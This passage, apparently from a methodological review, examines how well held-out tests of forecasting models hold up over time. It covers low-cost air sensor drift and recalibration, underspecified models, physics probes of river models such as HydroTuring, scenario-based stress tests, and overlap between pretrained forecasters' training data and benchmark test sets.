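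In this study the physics ensemble forecast heat records too rarely, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast the most extreme ones far too often. The two studies used different margins, grids and reference data. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the analysis that HRES starts from. Only 317,268 records appeared in both, so whether a given hour was outside the historical range often depended on the archive. Judged against ERA5, the physics ensemble had better Brier scores than the AI systems for records at midnight UTC. The AI systems scored better, by 7 to 19 per cent, when the forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

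A local record may also be less of an extrapolation than it seems. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a temperature London has never had before may be normal in southern Spain, and a global model has trained on both. They add that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The ship-fuel models trained on less than a year of data from a single ship, so the AI systems' success with weather records is little reason to expect those models to be accurate at a new draft.

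## How long does a test result last once sensors age and conditions change?

A held-out window that ends in October tests a model on the sensor's condition and the weather up to then. Both keep changing after the device moves to the street. In recent field studies, some calibrations failed within days and others still worked after more than three months.

### What makes a fitted model expire

The electrolyte in an electrochemical gas sensor degrades with age, sometimes slowly at first. *How Accurate Are Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors?* (Mercado-Velazquez, Escamilla-Ambrosio and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of an electrochemical ozone sensor in Wrocław, Poland. The sensor's R² against a reference instrument was above 0.90 for the first nine months and 0.83 at month 13, but had fallen below 0.04 by the end of the study. A test covering only the first nine months would have missed this decline.

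In a metal-oxide sensor, gas changes the electrical resistance of a heated film, and the device's software divides that resistance by the film's resistance in clean air to estimate the concentration. The clean-air resistance drifts over weeks, so readings become less accurate if the software keeps using the value measured at installation.

Dirt can also make sensors drift. Photoionisation detectors ionise organic vapours with an ultraviolet lamp and measure the resulting current. *Short-Term Machine-Learning Calibration of PID Sensors for Ambient VOC OH Reactivity* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists a dimming lamp and a contaminated lamp window among the causes of drift in these detectors.

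A calibration can fail as soon as a device is replaced, even by another unit of the same model. Mohandas Sivakumar, Segers and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems*, calibrated five devices of one design at two locations in the Brussels area. For particles up to 10 micrometres across, gradient boosting (a tree method related to XGBoost) reduced the mean absolute error from 9.0 µg/m³ for the raw readings to 3.9 on the device that supplied the training data. When they applied the model to another device at the same location, the error averaged 20.9, compared with 8.2 for the raw readings. A few pairs of devices with very large errors account for much of that average, and the devices in some pairs recorded in different seasons.

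Servicing a sensor can also make a test result out of date. If a technician resets the zero point so that the sensor reads 5 µg/m³ lower than before, a model fitted to the old readings will keep correcting for an offset that no longer exists.

Temperature and humidity also interfere with most of these sensors, but this interference recurs every year, so a model can learn to correct for it if the training data include the relevant season.

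### Ageing and weather can produce the same errors

Suppose a gas sensor is accurate in August and reads 6 µg/m³ too high in February. Either aging or cold could explain the whole error. Aging may have raised the readings by 1 µg/m³ a month for six months, or the sensor may read 0.4 µg/m³ too high for every degree colder than August, in a February that is 15 °C colder.

A check the following August would show how much of February's error of 6 µg/m³ came from ageing and how much from cold. If steady ageing caused all of it, the sensor will read 12 µg/m³ too high by then, and if cold caused all of it, the error will be zero. An error of 4 µg/m³ would mean that ageing adds a third of a µg/m³ each month, so 2 µg/m³ of February's error came from ageing and 4 from cold. A builder who can't wait a year can start with two sensors, install one and store the other. Running them side by side in February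 exposes both to the same cold, so a difference between their readings would suggest ageing, although storage may age a sensor too.

Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues placed low-cost sensors beside government monitoring stations at two roadside sites 1.6 km apart in east London and averaged the readings over 15 minutes. They trained on data from 16 April to 30 October 2025 and tested on data from 1 November to mid-February 2026. For each sensor, they compared 15 combinations of model type and inputs on the last quarter of the training records and kept the best. The stations don't measure carbon monoxide, so for that gas the researchers compared the low-cost sensor with a factory-calibrated electrochemical one that costs several times as much.

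| Pollutant | Monthly R² at Queen Mary University | Monthly R² at King Edward Memorial Park |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.42 to 0.74 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.54 in November, then 0.76 to 0.93 | 0.79 in November, 0.23 in February |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.54 in November, −1.06 in February | 0.56 in November, −0.28 in February |

Every test month was colder and later than every training month, so Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of season from that of sensor ageing in the nitrogen dioxide result. They suggest extending the record into the next spring.

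In the carbon monoxide results, only one of the two sensors declined, although both had been outdoors for the same length of time and went through the same winter in the same part of London. Neither age nor season alone explains that, so the cause is probably something about the site or the individual units, including the electrochemical sensors used as the standard, which can also drift.

The February figures need some caution because the researchers took the devices in for maintenance on 11 and 12 February, leaving less than two weeks of data for that month. R² also depends on how much the concentrations vary, so a monthly RMSE would be a better measure of how much worse the readings became.

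The more expensive nitrogen dioxide sensor failed in the same months as the cheap one. Its readings still rose and fell with the reference about as closely as the cheap sensor's, but they had an average offset of 7 to 9 µg/m³. Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues point out that an electrochemical cell's baseline depends on temperature. An offset is the easiest kind of error to correct if someone can measure it.

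The choice of model also affected winter performance. For nitrogen dioxide at the university site, two of the 15 candidates differed by only 0.5 per cent in validation RMSE, but their R² on the winter months differed by 0.3. Validation on late summer and autumn data could not show which would perform better in winter.

### Other tests on later periods

The indoor dataset of Yun and colleagues covers a shorter time, six months. Their long-term test measures how much each model's RMSE grew from the first to the last of four scoring periods. If the readings are spread evenly, each period lasts about 18 days, and the last begins about eight weeks after the first. The RMSE of Yun and colleagues' own model rose by 24.6 per cent for carbon monoxide and 57.2 per cent for very fine particles, with the other three quantities in between, so its mean squared error rose by 55 to 147 per cent. The seven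 competing models did worse overall, with RMSE rises of between 28.6 and 108.8 per cent.

Besides the change of season, the reference sensors may have contributed to these rises in error. Yun and colleagues classed their sensors as "low-cost" or "reference" by market price. The temperature reference, for instance, is a DHT22, an inexpensive part from the same family as the DHT11 it is meant to correct. Either sensor in such a pair may have drifted, and the error would grow in the same way whichever one did.

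Yang and colleagues tested a much shorter calibration. They ran four photoionisation detectors next to a mass spectrometer in Guangzhou for a few days in late October. They wanted to estimate how fast the organic vapours in the air react with hydroxyl radicals, a reaction that contributes to ozone formation. They trained a model for each detector on ten-second averages from the 24 hours of 26 October and scored it on the other days.

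For one detector, the RMSE of an XGBoost model reached about 2.7 per second on 29 October, which is 16 per cent of the average reactivity and more than 2 per second above its value on 26 October. Some of that increase is probably an artefact, because the 26 October score comes from a test portion of that day's records. Yang and colleagues split those records at random, so nearly every test record would have had a training record seconds away.

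Lamp ageing probably did not cause such a fast decline, because the lowest correlation, below 0.30, was on 24 October, two days before the training data, when the lamp was newer. Rain late in the campaign raised the humidity, and the mixture of vapours also varied from day to day. Temperature was the most influential input for this detector, ahead of its own signal. A single day contains only one temperature cycle, so the model may have partly learned the pattern of that particular day.

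Yang and colleagues recommend recalibrating such detectors every few days, and at least weekly. That seems reasonable for a model trained on one day of data. A model trained over a longer period, with more kinds of weather, might stay accurate for longer, but their data cover too short a time to test this.

In *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) used an electronic nose with 17 metal-oxide channels to screen the breath of 1,234 people for eight diseases over 13 weeks. Across ten methods, the AUC, the ranking measure also used in the ad-click study, was 0.05 to 0.12 lower on held-out weeks than in random cross-validation.

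The signals deteriorated visibly between day 2 and day 53, but drift may not explain the whole difference. The clinics didn't recruit groups evenly over time. Tuberculosis patients, for example, came only in the last two weeks and at a second site. In a random split, a model can benefit from recognising when a sample was taken, as the ship models may have done. Some held-out weeks also came before the training weeks; for diabetes, the test used weeks 1 to 3. Those scores measure how well a model works at a different time, not how it holds up as the sensor ages.

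### Reading a period-by-period table

A single later window can't show whether errors are growing, returning or staying high after a jump. To find out, the builder can cut the record into periods, train a model on each one and score it on every later period. In a table of the results, each row is a training period and each column is a test period.

The next table gives the RMSE in µg/m³ for three imaginary sensors. Each has random errors of 4 µg/m³, and its model can only subtract the average offset from the quarter it was trained on. The first sensor's offset grows by 2 µg/m³ a quarter. The second sensor's offset is 0 µg/m³ in winter, 3 in spring and autumn, and 6 in summer. The third sensor's offset jumps by 6 µg/m³ at the start of autumn, when someone replaces a part.

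| Cause of error | Model trained in | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady ageing | First winter | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| Steady ageing | Autumn | – | – | – | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Season | First winter | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Season | Autumn | – | – | – | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Replaced part | First winter | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
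| Replaced part | Autumn | – | – | – | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With steady ageing, the error depends only on the time since training, so both models have an RMSE of 4.5 one quarter after training. With seasonal interference, the winter model's error returns to its original level after a full year. Replacing a part raises the error on the same date for every model trained before the replacement, but does not affect models trained afterwards.

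A record that ran only from the first winter to the summer would show a rising error for both the ageing sensor and the seasonal one. Telling them apart takes more than a year of data, or at least a return to the training season. Real tables mix all three patterns, and each number in them is an uncertain estimate from a single window. If every model does badly in one test period, including the model trained just before it, that period may have been harder to predict, or the reference instrument may have been faulty.

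Vela and co-authors popularised this kind of analysis in 2022. They tracked linear regression, Random Forest, XGBoost and a simple neural network on data from health care, transport, finance and weather, and reported that 91 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset got worse with time. All four models are still common in sensor calibration.

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested neural networks on images and text, not sensor data. They trained the networks on all data up to a given date and scored them on every period before and after it. In one task, the networks classified portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. The best convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image, were right on 92.8 per cent of held-out portraits from the last period in their training data. On later periods, their accuracy fell by nearly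 14 percentage points. The accuracy of a small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure fell by only 7.1 points.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models with the best scores at training time are often the least robust afterwards. However, a model that declines less can still score lower. On later years, the convolutional networks still averaged about 79 per cent, against about 62 for the small network. They lost their lead only on the most distant years, when every model scored close to chance. The models that fitted best also declined fastest when predicting star ratings from product reviews, but most models declined by similar amounts when sorting scientific papers by subject.

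The summary figure also mixes the effect of ageing with the effect of having little training data. It is the average score at the time of training minus the average score over all later periods. With ten periods there are 45 later scores. Nine come from the model trained on the first period alone, and one comes from the model trained on nine periods. The average therefore gives the most weight to the models with the least data. For sensors, training periods of equal length avoid this problem.

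The same logic applies to language models. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, scored 19 open models on 12 sets of questions and documents with known dates, then used the earlier scores to predict each model's score on the next year's material. Predicting from the latest year's score alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting from the average of all earlier years. With monthly scores the error was about a fifth lower, but this did not help in choosing the best model because much of the error was common to all of them. Thomas and colleagues recommend keeping the date of every test item, which is also good practice for sensor records.

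### What official tests cover

The US Environmental Protection Agency published a voluntary test protocol for fine-particle sensors in 2021. Testers place at least three units beside a regulatory-grade monitor for two periods of at least 30 days each. The protocol's targets for daily averages include an R² of at least 0.70 and an RMSE of at most 7 µg/m³, or 30 per cent of the mean concentration.

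A sensor that meets these targets has worked for about two months at the test sites. The ozone sensor in Wrocław would probably have done well in any 30-day test during its first nine months. Results can also differ between nearby sites. With the manufacturer's calibration, the fine-particle sensors of Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues had an R² of 0.61 at one London site and 0.19 at the other. These figures are for 15-minute averages, which are harder to match than daily ones.

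European rules limit the relative expanded uncertainty of a reading, which is roughly twice its standard uncertainty divided by the concentration. For indicative measurements of nitrogen dioxide, which have looser requirements than official monitoring, the limit is 25 per cent. A sensor with a constant standard uncertainty of 6.9 µg/m³ meets this limit at 55 µg/m³, but at 20 µg/m³ its relative expanded uncertainty is 69 per cent.

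In *Concept Drift Mitigation in Low-Cost Air Quality Monitoring Networks*, D'Elia, Ferro and colleagues (2024) counted one of their sensors as passing after an update, although it met the limit only above 51 to 55 µg/m³. A sensor like that would hardly ever meet the limit at the two London sites, where nitrogen dioxide was mostly between 2 and 30 parts per billion, or about 4 to 57 µg/m³.

### Checking a sensor after the test

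The most direct check is to bring back a reference instrument, which has to stay longer if errors persist longer. If a sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 5 µg/m³ and a correlation time of six hours, one week contains about 14 independent readings, enough to estimate the average offset to within about 3 µg/m³. This would easily reveal the offset of 7 to 9 µg/m³ in the London sensors, but a drift of 1 µg/m³ a month would take about three months to become detectable. The result also applies only to that week's weather.

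Some networks correct for sensor drift without a site visit. D'Elia and colleagues describe using a regulatory station some distance away as the reference during the early morning, when traffic is light and concentrations are low and similar across an area. Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues estimate the clean-air resistance of their metal-oxide sensors each day from the cleanest-looking night readings of the past two weeks. This needs no reference instrument, but it assumes that the air gets clean at night. Their nitrogen dioxide calibration still failed in February, when even a linear model that used the corrected signal had a negative R².

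Drift alarms look for changes in the device's own data. Mohandas Sivakumar and colleagues train a Random Forest to predict each sensor on a device from all the others. They then watch the difference between the measured and predicted values, divided by its usual standard deviation. Call the result z. One of their four statistical tests, CUSUM, adds up small deviations. A common version is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5),

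with an alarm when S exceeds 5. If drift has moved z up by 1, S grows by about 0.5 with each reading, and the alarm sounds after about ten readings. A simple rule that flags any z above 3 would catch only 2.3 per cent of them. The price is that S also builds up when ordinary errors stay on one side for hours, so strongly autocorrelated data cause false alarms.

To test the alarms, Mohandas Sivakumar and colleagues added artificial drift that grew steadily to a quarter of the sensor's range. The alarms worked well for ultraviolet light, very fine particles, temperature, humidity and carbon monoxide, which could be predicted from the other sensors' readings. They caught only 2 per cent of the drifting pressure readings. The carbon dioxide alarm was also on for 34 per cent of healthy readings, which makes it useless in practice. Nobody knows yet how the method performs on real ageing, which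 may be slower or less regular.

This kind of alarm doesn't identify the cause, so someone still has to check the device before replacing it. The target sensor or one of the sensors used to predict it may have drifted, or the weather may have moved outside the range of the forest's training data. Two sensors that drift together may not set off any alarm.

D'Elia and colleagues used a simpler trigger on data from Portici, near Naples, in early 2020. They compared the distributions of recent temperatures and nitrogen dioxide estimates with those in the training data. The trigger fires when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds 0.3. For instance, if half of the training hours were colder than 10 °C, it fires once more than 80 per cent of recent hours are. A change of season can set it off even if the model is still accurate in the cold, and a shift in the estimates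 may reflect a real change in the air.

In D'Elia and colleagues' data, the alarm went off after about four weeks. Reference data from the following week describe the new conditions best, but the readings stay unreliable while those data are collected. D'Elia and colleagues instead updated the calibration with reference data from the week of the alarm, using a combination of two calibration models. At high concentrations, this kept the readings within the European limit for at least three more weeks on every device.

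Users can set a recalibration schedule from a table of errors by period, before any alarm goes off. Suppose users of the steadily ageing sensor in the example can accept an RMSE of up to 6 µg/m³. The RMSE is 5.7 two quarters after training and 7.2 after three, so refitting every two quarters is enough if reference values arrive immediately. If they arrive a quarter late, a model fitted on winter data can't be used until summer, when its RMSE is already 5.7. By autumn its RMSE is over the limit, so the sensor needs refitting every quarter.

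## Can a model with low error on unseen periods still be wrong about the system?

A model can fail after its test because a sensor has aged. It can also fail when nothing about the system has changed, because very different models can fit the same record and predict the following weeks equally well before their predictions diverge.

### Different models with the same fit

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic. Of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. Infected people pass the disease on at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average, so

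dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. The three pairs of values below all give a growth rate of 0.1 a day, so cases double about every seven days. The share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

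| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 30% |

In a city of a million people, epidemic models that fit the same early infections could forecast a peak of about 4,300 infections or 300,000. A held-out window in the next week or two wouldn't separate these models, because almost everyone would still be susceptible. The data start to separate them only when the epidemic has infected enough people to slow down, and by then the forecast of the peak is much less useful. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early infections, the forecast depended on the starting value they chose for D, the average infectious period. Epidemiologists use other data to choose between such models, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

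D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found this in a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so it hardly matters which one of a group the model uses. They built 1,000 versions that used different variants from these groups, and all had similar errors on British people. Errors on other people varied far more, and the rank correlation between the versions' errors on the two populations was only 0.135. They also trained neural networks, now several generations old, that differed only in small choices such as the random seed. These scored about the same on ordinary test sets but differently on tests with altered or unusual inputs.

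Hydrologists have long debated this question. Beven (2006), in *A Manifesto for the Equifinality Thesis*, asked them to take seriously the possibility that many models of a river are acceptable and that the data aren't enough to choose one. The term "equifinality" comes from the study of landforms, where different processes can produce similar hills or valleys.

A model can have low error and still be wrong about the system if its errors compensate for each other. Beven notes that river models commonly predict too little flow when rain returns after a long dry period. If the fitting procedure is also allowed to adjust the rainfall data, it can raise the rainfall in those storms and lower it in later ones. This improves the fit, but the adjustments may have little to do with the actual errors in the rain gauge data.

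Beven's remedy is to set limits of acceptable error in advance, reject every model that breaks one, and forecast with all the remaining models. In an early example from geophysics, Press (1968) generated five million random models of the Earth's interior and compared them with the planet's mass, its moment of inertia, the travel times of earthquake waves and 97 periods at which the Earth vibrates. The standard model of the time failed these tests. Six of the random models passed, and Press then discarded three of them as implausible.

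Using several kinds of measurement helped there, but Beven reports that extra measurements from inside a catchment have done disappointingly little to narrow down river models. Strict limits can also rule out every version of a model. Researchers modelling algae in a Dutch lake had to widen their limits by half before any version of their simplest model passed.

### A river model that loses 15 per cent of its water

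In the HydroTuring project, Li and colleagues fitted two simple models to the same daily record of river flow. One conserves water, while the other sends 15 per cent of its incoming water to an unreported sink. Their Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies (R² for river flow) were 0.97 and 0.93, and a widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good. Li and colleagues connect this result with what the hydrologist James Kirchner (2006) described as getting the right answer for the wrong reason.

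A model that loses water can still predict river flow accurately if it also gets another quantity wrong. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year, of which 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. A model that fails to account for 150 mm can predict the 400 mm correctly if it simulates only 450 mm of evaporation. It would be adequate for forecasting river flow, but an estimate of crop water uptake based on its evaporation would be 25 per cent too low.

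The efficiency ranks the two models correctly, since the leaky model's squared error is more than twice the other's (0.07/0.03), so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that it can't tell them apart. But a modeller who had only the leaky model couldn't tell from its score that it was losing water. Li and colleagues don't report whether the scores come from the years used for fitting or from later ones. Testing on later years might not have changed much, because the model loses the same share of water every year and the other errors that hide the loss would still hide it in similar weather.

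### Testing a model with two versions of the same weather

HydroTuring has 37 tests, called probes, that check whether a river model conserves mass (24 probes), energy (7) and momentum (6). For each run, the software generates artificial weather, usually for one invented catchment, and gives it to the model, which returns its predictions without access to the pass marks. Eighteen probes compare two or more runs of the same case.

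In the warming probe, the model runs once with the original weather and again with the same rain but air 3 °C warmer. Warmer air can evaporate more water, so runoff (the water that reaches the river) must fall by at least a tenth of the increase in evaporative demand. In another probe, the model gets the same month of weather in one-minute, hourly and daily steps, and the total runoff must agree within 10 per cent. No historical record contains these comparisons, because each day's weather happens only once.

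A probe can be wrong too, so Li and colleagues tested the probes on 77 reference models. They built 18 to obey the relevant law exactly and 59 with a deliberate defect. A probe enters the collection only if the models that should pass do and those that should fail do. One defective model calculates soil water as whatever amount makes the budget balance, so it passes the budget check, but it fails because its soil holds impossible amounts of water.

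These checks also helped to set the limits. A model passes the basic water-budget probe if it loses no more than 5 per cent of the rain. The worst real model lost 2.5 per cent and the leaky one lost 15, so any limit between 2.6 and 15 per cent would pass and fail the same models.

A single run of a probe can miss a defect. A defective model that caps runoff at 25 mm a day passed the extreme-rain probe on 4 of 10 sets of random weather. Every probe therefore uses at least three sets, and a model has to pass on all of them. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those ten sets, 116 include at least one that exposes the defect.

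### What 32 river models did

Li and colleagues ran 32 models on the 37 probes. The models passed 474 of the 1,184 combinations and failed 131. The other 579, or 49 per cent, have no score, mostly because the model doesn't output a quantity the probe needs. Only three of the 28 models with at least five scores passed every probe they were scored on, and those three were exact reference models included for comparison.

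No model failed the check on the long-term water budget. The failures mostly occurred when an input changed or because a model's output included impossible amounts of stored or evaporated water. In one model, the soil held 363 mm of water when it had room for only 320 mm.

The seven models that Li and colleagues class as AI-based passed 74 per cent of the probes they could be scored on, and the 22 physical models passed 76 per cent. They conclude that the type of model doesn't by itself predict physical consistency. This comparison is limited evidence about machine learning in general, because five of the seven are snapshots of one network at different points in its training, and they account for 101 of the 133 scores. That network has water conservation built in. Another of the seven puts learned parameters into a conventional river model. The only one with neither feature passed 5 of 11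 probes, or 45 per cent, though these 11 include four of the five probes that the models failed most often.

The five snapshots are a recent parallel to what D'Amour and colleagues found. All five balance the water budget to within 0.001 per cent of the rain, but they fail between two and six other probes, and which ones they fail changes during training. The best snapshot came from the 27th pass through the training data and the worst from the 2,707th. The comparison is incomplete because Li and colleagues don't give the snapshots' errors on river flow. The snapshots that fail more probes may predict river flow better or worse than the others.

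### The pretrained flood model

The model without a built-in water budget is an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory of earlier inputs from step to step. Its weights are public and come from the line of models behind Google's global flood forecasts. It outputs only river flow, so it could be scored on only 11 probes.

| Probe | What the LSTM did | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest storm made up to 10 times bigger | 35 of 526 mm of added rain ran off | At least 10% | Fail |
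| Two years without rain | A steady 0.3 mm a day | Flow declines | Fail |
| Hourly instead of daily weather | Runoff changed by 73.8% of the rain | At most 10% | Fail |
| Warmer air | Runoff fell by 0.088 per unit of extra demand | At least 0.10 | Fail |
| Snow falls as rain | Runoff changed by 8.4% of the rain | At most 5% | Fail |
| 120 mm of rain added on one day | Flow was 0.18 mm a day lower on a later day | Never lower | Fail |
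| Storm on wet and dry ground | 16.4 mm more runoff on wet ground | More on wet | Pass |

It also passed four other probes. For example, it didn't react to a storm before the storm fell, and it reached a steady state under constant weather.

The LSTM's failure on extreme rain is the most serious one for a flood model. The invented catchment's soil can hold 320 mm, so even completely dry ground couldn't have absorbed 526 mm of rain. A model that conserves water sent 56 to 100 per cent of the extra rain to the river, while the LSTM sent 7 per cent. Some older AI weather models similarly underpredicted record heat.

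The other failures need more careful interpretation. The warming result narrowly misses the limit, although the exact model's response was more than twice as large. The LSTM has no input for the length of a time step, so it treats an hourly rainfall rate as a daily total. This error comes as much from how the model is used as from what it learned.

Li and colleagues also had to use substitutes for some of the LSTM's inputs. The probes don't include net radiation or air pressure, so the team derived these from the available weather variables. They took the catchment's characteristics from the first year of artificial weather or set them to the training-data average. They state that the results apply to the released weights with these substitutes, not to the operational forecasting system.

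In an early run of the model with learned parameters, one reasonable choice for a missing characteristic reduced the relative variability of the model's runoff from 1.1 to 0.07 and changed two verdicts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell a violation of physics from a network's trouble with an unfamiliar catchment. They plan to repeat the tests with real catchments.

### Stress tests built from scenarios

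Most forecasting models can't be checked against conservation laws the way river models can. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, propose a way to test any forecaster under chosen difficulties. Each test case consists of an altered input, the value to predict, the scenario's parameters, the rule that alters the input, and a difficulty score that rises with the parameters.

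For example, a test of a model that forecasts electricity demand from temperature could simulate a temperature sensor that drifts by 0.1 °C an hour. The length of the drift is the parameter, and the final offset is the difficulty score, which is 1 °C after 10 hours and 4 °C after 40. The builder scores the model at each length and plots the error against drift length instead of reporting one average.

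Zhao and colleagues argue that an average can't describe failures. A model that is off by 5 units every day has the same RMSE over 100 days as one that is perfect on 99 days and off by 50 on the other. A power company would plan very differently for the two. Plotting the errors by date would reveal the difference, though, even with an ordinary held-out window. The benefit of scenarios is that they can cover conditions the window didn't contain.

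Their proposal is an argument for a method and includes no test results. It's also less clear how the method would work when the scenario changes the outcome. A drifting sensor doesn't affect how much electricity people use, so the right answer stays the same. But in an artificial heat wave, someone has to decide how much more electricity people would use, so the test measures agreement with that person's model of demand. HydroTuring avoids much of this difficulty because physics fixes the total amount of water.

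### Winter Storm Uri and the lockdowns

Zhao and colleagues' main example is Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. They describe record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor failures that followed from one another and led to a blackout that lasted days and affected millions of people. They cite a federal report and a study of the blackout for the frozen plants, but give no source for the sensor failures or for their statement that the demand models had low errors on held-out data beforehand.

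The storm is also an awkward example of a forecasting failure. A better demand forecast wouldn't have thawed the power plants. Meters also record only the electricity people received during a blackout, so scoring a demand forecast for those days requires first estimating how much more they would have used.

According to Zhao and colleagues, well-calibrated models of electricity demand made errors several times their usual size during the pandemic lockdowns. The relation between inputs and target had changed, so the same temperature, hour and weekday now went with a different demand. Testing on held-out windows from before 2020 could not have revealed this change.

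A list of scenarios written in 2019 probably wouldn't have included a lockdown by name. But Zhao and colleagues want every benchmark to cover four families of failure, and one of them, a lasting change in a single series, includes a sudden drop in demand that doesn't go away. A test for such a change would have shown how long each model takes to recover, without anyone having to foresee the cause.

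### Who chooses the scenarios?

Zhao and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that larger models will have seen enough past crises to cope with new ones. They reply that remembering old extremes is different from anticipating new ones, which is reasonable, but only a test could show how far it applies to a particular model. The second is that real disasters are better evidence than invented ones. They reply that real disasters are too rare to test a model thoroughly. The third is that developers will tune their models to published scenarios. They expect this to happen, and suggest keeping some combinations of parameters secret.

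They offer less guidance on who should choose the scenarios. One advantage of a historical record is that nobody picked its weather to suit a model. A company that designs its own stress tests can, without any dishonesty, choose scenarios it had already considered while building the model. It seems better for the buyer or a regulator to choose them before seeing any results.

Li and colleagues write that specialists disagree about tolerances and about what counts as a violation. HydroTuring now requires two reviewers to approve each new probe, and a committee of four to six people, still being formed, will settle disputes and approve changes to limits. The choice of limit can change a result, since the LSTM's warming run in the table would have passed with a limit of 0.08.

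A stress test also doesn't show how likely each scenario is. Suppose model A has an MSE of 4 on ordinary days and 400 in heat waves, and model B has 5 and 100. B has the lower average error only if heat waves take up more than one day in 301, or about 1.2 days a year, so the buyer still needs an estimate of how often heat waves will occur.

### Does a forecaster need to be right about the mechanism?

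Someone who only wants to know tomorrow's river level could reply that none of this matters as long as the forecasts are good. To see when that's right, take a building whose thermostat sets the heating power h, in kilowatts, from the outside temperature o:

h = 0.18 × (20 − o).

Suppose each kilowatt of heating warms a room by 5 °C, so the room's temperature is o + 5h, where o is the outdoor temperature in °C and h is the heating power in kilowatts. While a thermostat holds the room at 18 °C, three formulas fit every past record perfectly and would have zero error on any later window. For a day when it is 0 °C outside and the heating runs at 3.6 kW, all three predict 18 °C.

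| Formula for the room's temperature | Freezing day, thermostat on | Freezing day, heating off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 − 0.56h | 18 °C | 20 °C |
| 18 + 0.1o | 18 °C | 18 °C |
| o + 5h | 18 °C | 0 °C |

Any of the three can forecast the room's temperature while the thermostat works as before, and knowing the mechanism adds nothing. The leaky river model is likewise adequate for forecasting in an undisturbed catchment with familiar weather. Li and colleagues say that passing every probe doesn't make a model accurate on a real river, and acknowledge that neural networks predict river flow as well as physical models or better. For forecasting tomorrow's river level, a low error on unseen periods is therefore more relevant evidence than passing the probes.

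The reply fails once someone uses the model to control the system. The formula 20 − 0.56h implies that cutting the heating by 1.8 kW would make the room 1 °C warmer, but the cut would actually make it 9 °C colder. Anyone can find the right formula by deliberately changing only the heating for a few hours and measuring the room temperature. Another year of ordinary records wouldn't help, because the thermostat would still make the heating depend on the outside temperature.

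Low error on unseen periods also fails as evidence when someone changes the system itself. In one HydroTuring probe, irrigation takes 380 mm of water out of the catchment over ten years. Of the 27 models that Li and colleagues could score on it, 20 showed no change in any part of their water budget. Most of these may have no way to use information about the irrigation. They can still forecast a river well where nobody takes much water out, but a planner could not use them to estimate the effect of a new irrigation scheme, because they would predict no change in the river.

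New conditions are a less clear-cut case. The LSTM's response to extreme rain suggests that a model can make large errors in a storm bigger than any in its training data, and a correct account of where the water goes would help. But a model can sometimes recover from a change it doesn't represent by using recent measurements. If a lockdown cuts electricity demand by 15 per cent overnight, a model based only on temperature and the calendar will predict too much until someone refits it. A forecast that repeats the value from the same hour a week earlier will be just as wrong for seven days and then recover, even though it contains nothing about lockdowns or why people use electricity.

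## Is a later period still unseen for a model pretrained on public data?

Someone who trains a model knows what data went into it and can leave out a later period. A user of a pretrained forecaster usually can't, because the developer has already trained it on a large collection of mostly public series. If that collection runs to 2024, holding out 2023 as the test year doesn't keep that year out of the training data.

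Users often cannot check whether a model has already seen a later period. Nicolaysen notes that Mistral AI discloses neither the training data of its Timestral models nor the date those data end. Researchers also tend to take their test series from the same public archives that developers train on. A low error may then mean that the model forecasts well or that it trained on the outcomes. Zhao and colleagues argue that this weakens held-out error as evidence that a pretrained model generalises.

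### Tracing the training data

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data used for 22 pretrained forecasters. They found 401 datasets, of which only 6 per cent (about 24) had never been used to train any of the models. Each team had combined the datasets differently, so one model's test set is often part of another's training data. For example, some teams pretrained on a record of Australian electricity demand that others used to test forecasting on unfamiliar data.

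Overlaps are hard to spot because archives rename and transform their data. The dataset "Elecdemand" is part of the same Australian record, divided by 1,000. The training collection of Amazon's Chronos models includes solar power from every US state at 5-minute and hourly intervals. GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, tests models on the Alabama part of that data at intervals from 10 minutes to a week. A search for identical values would miss most of these overlaps.

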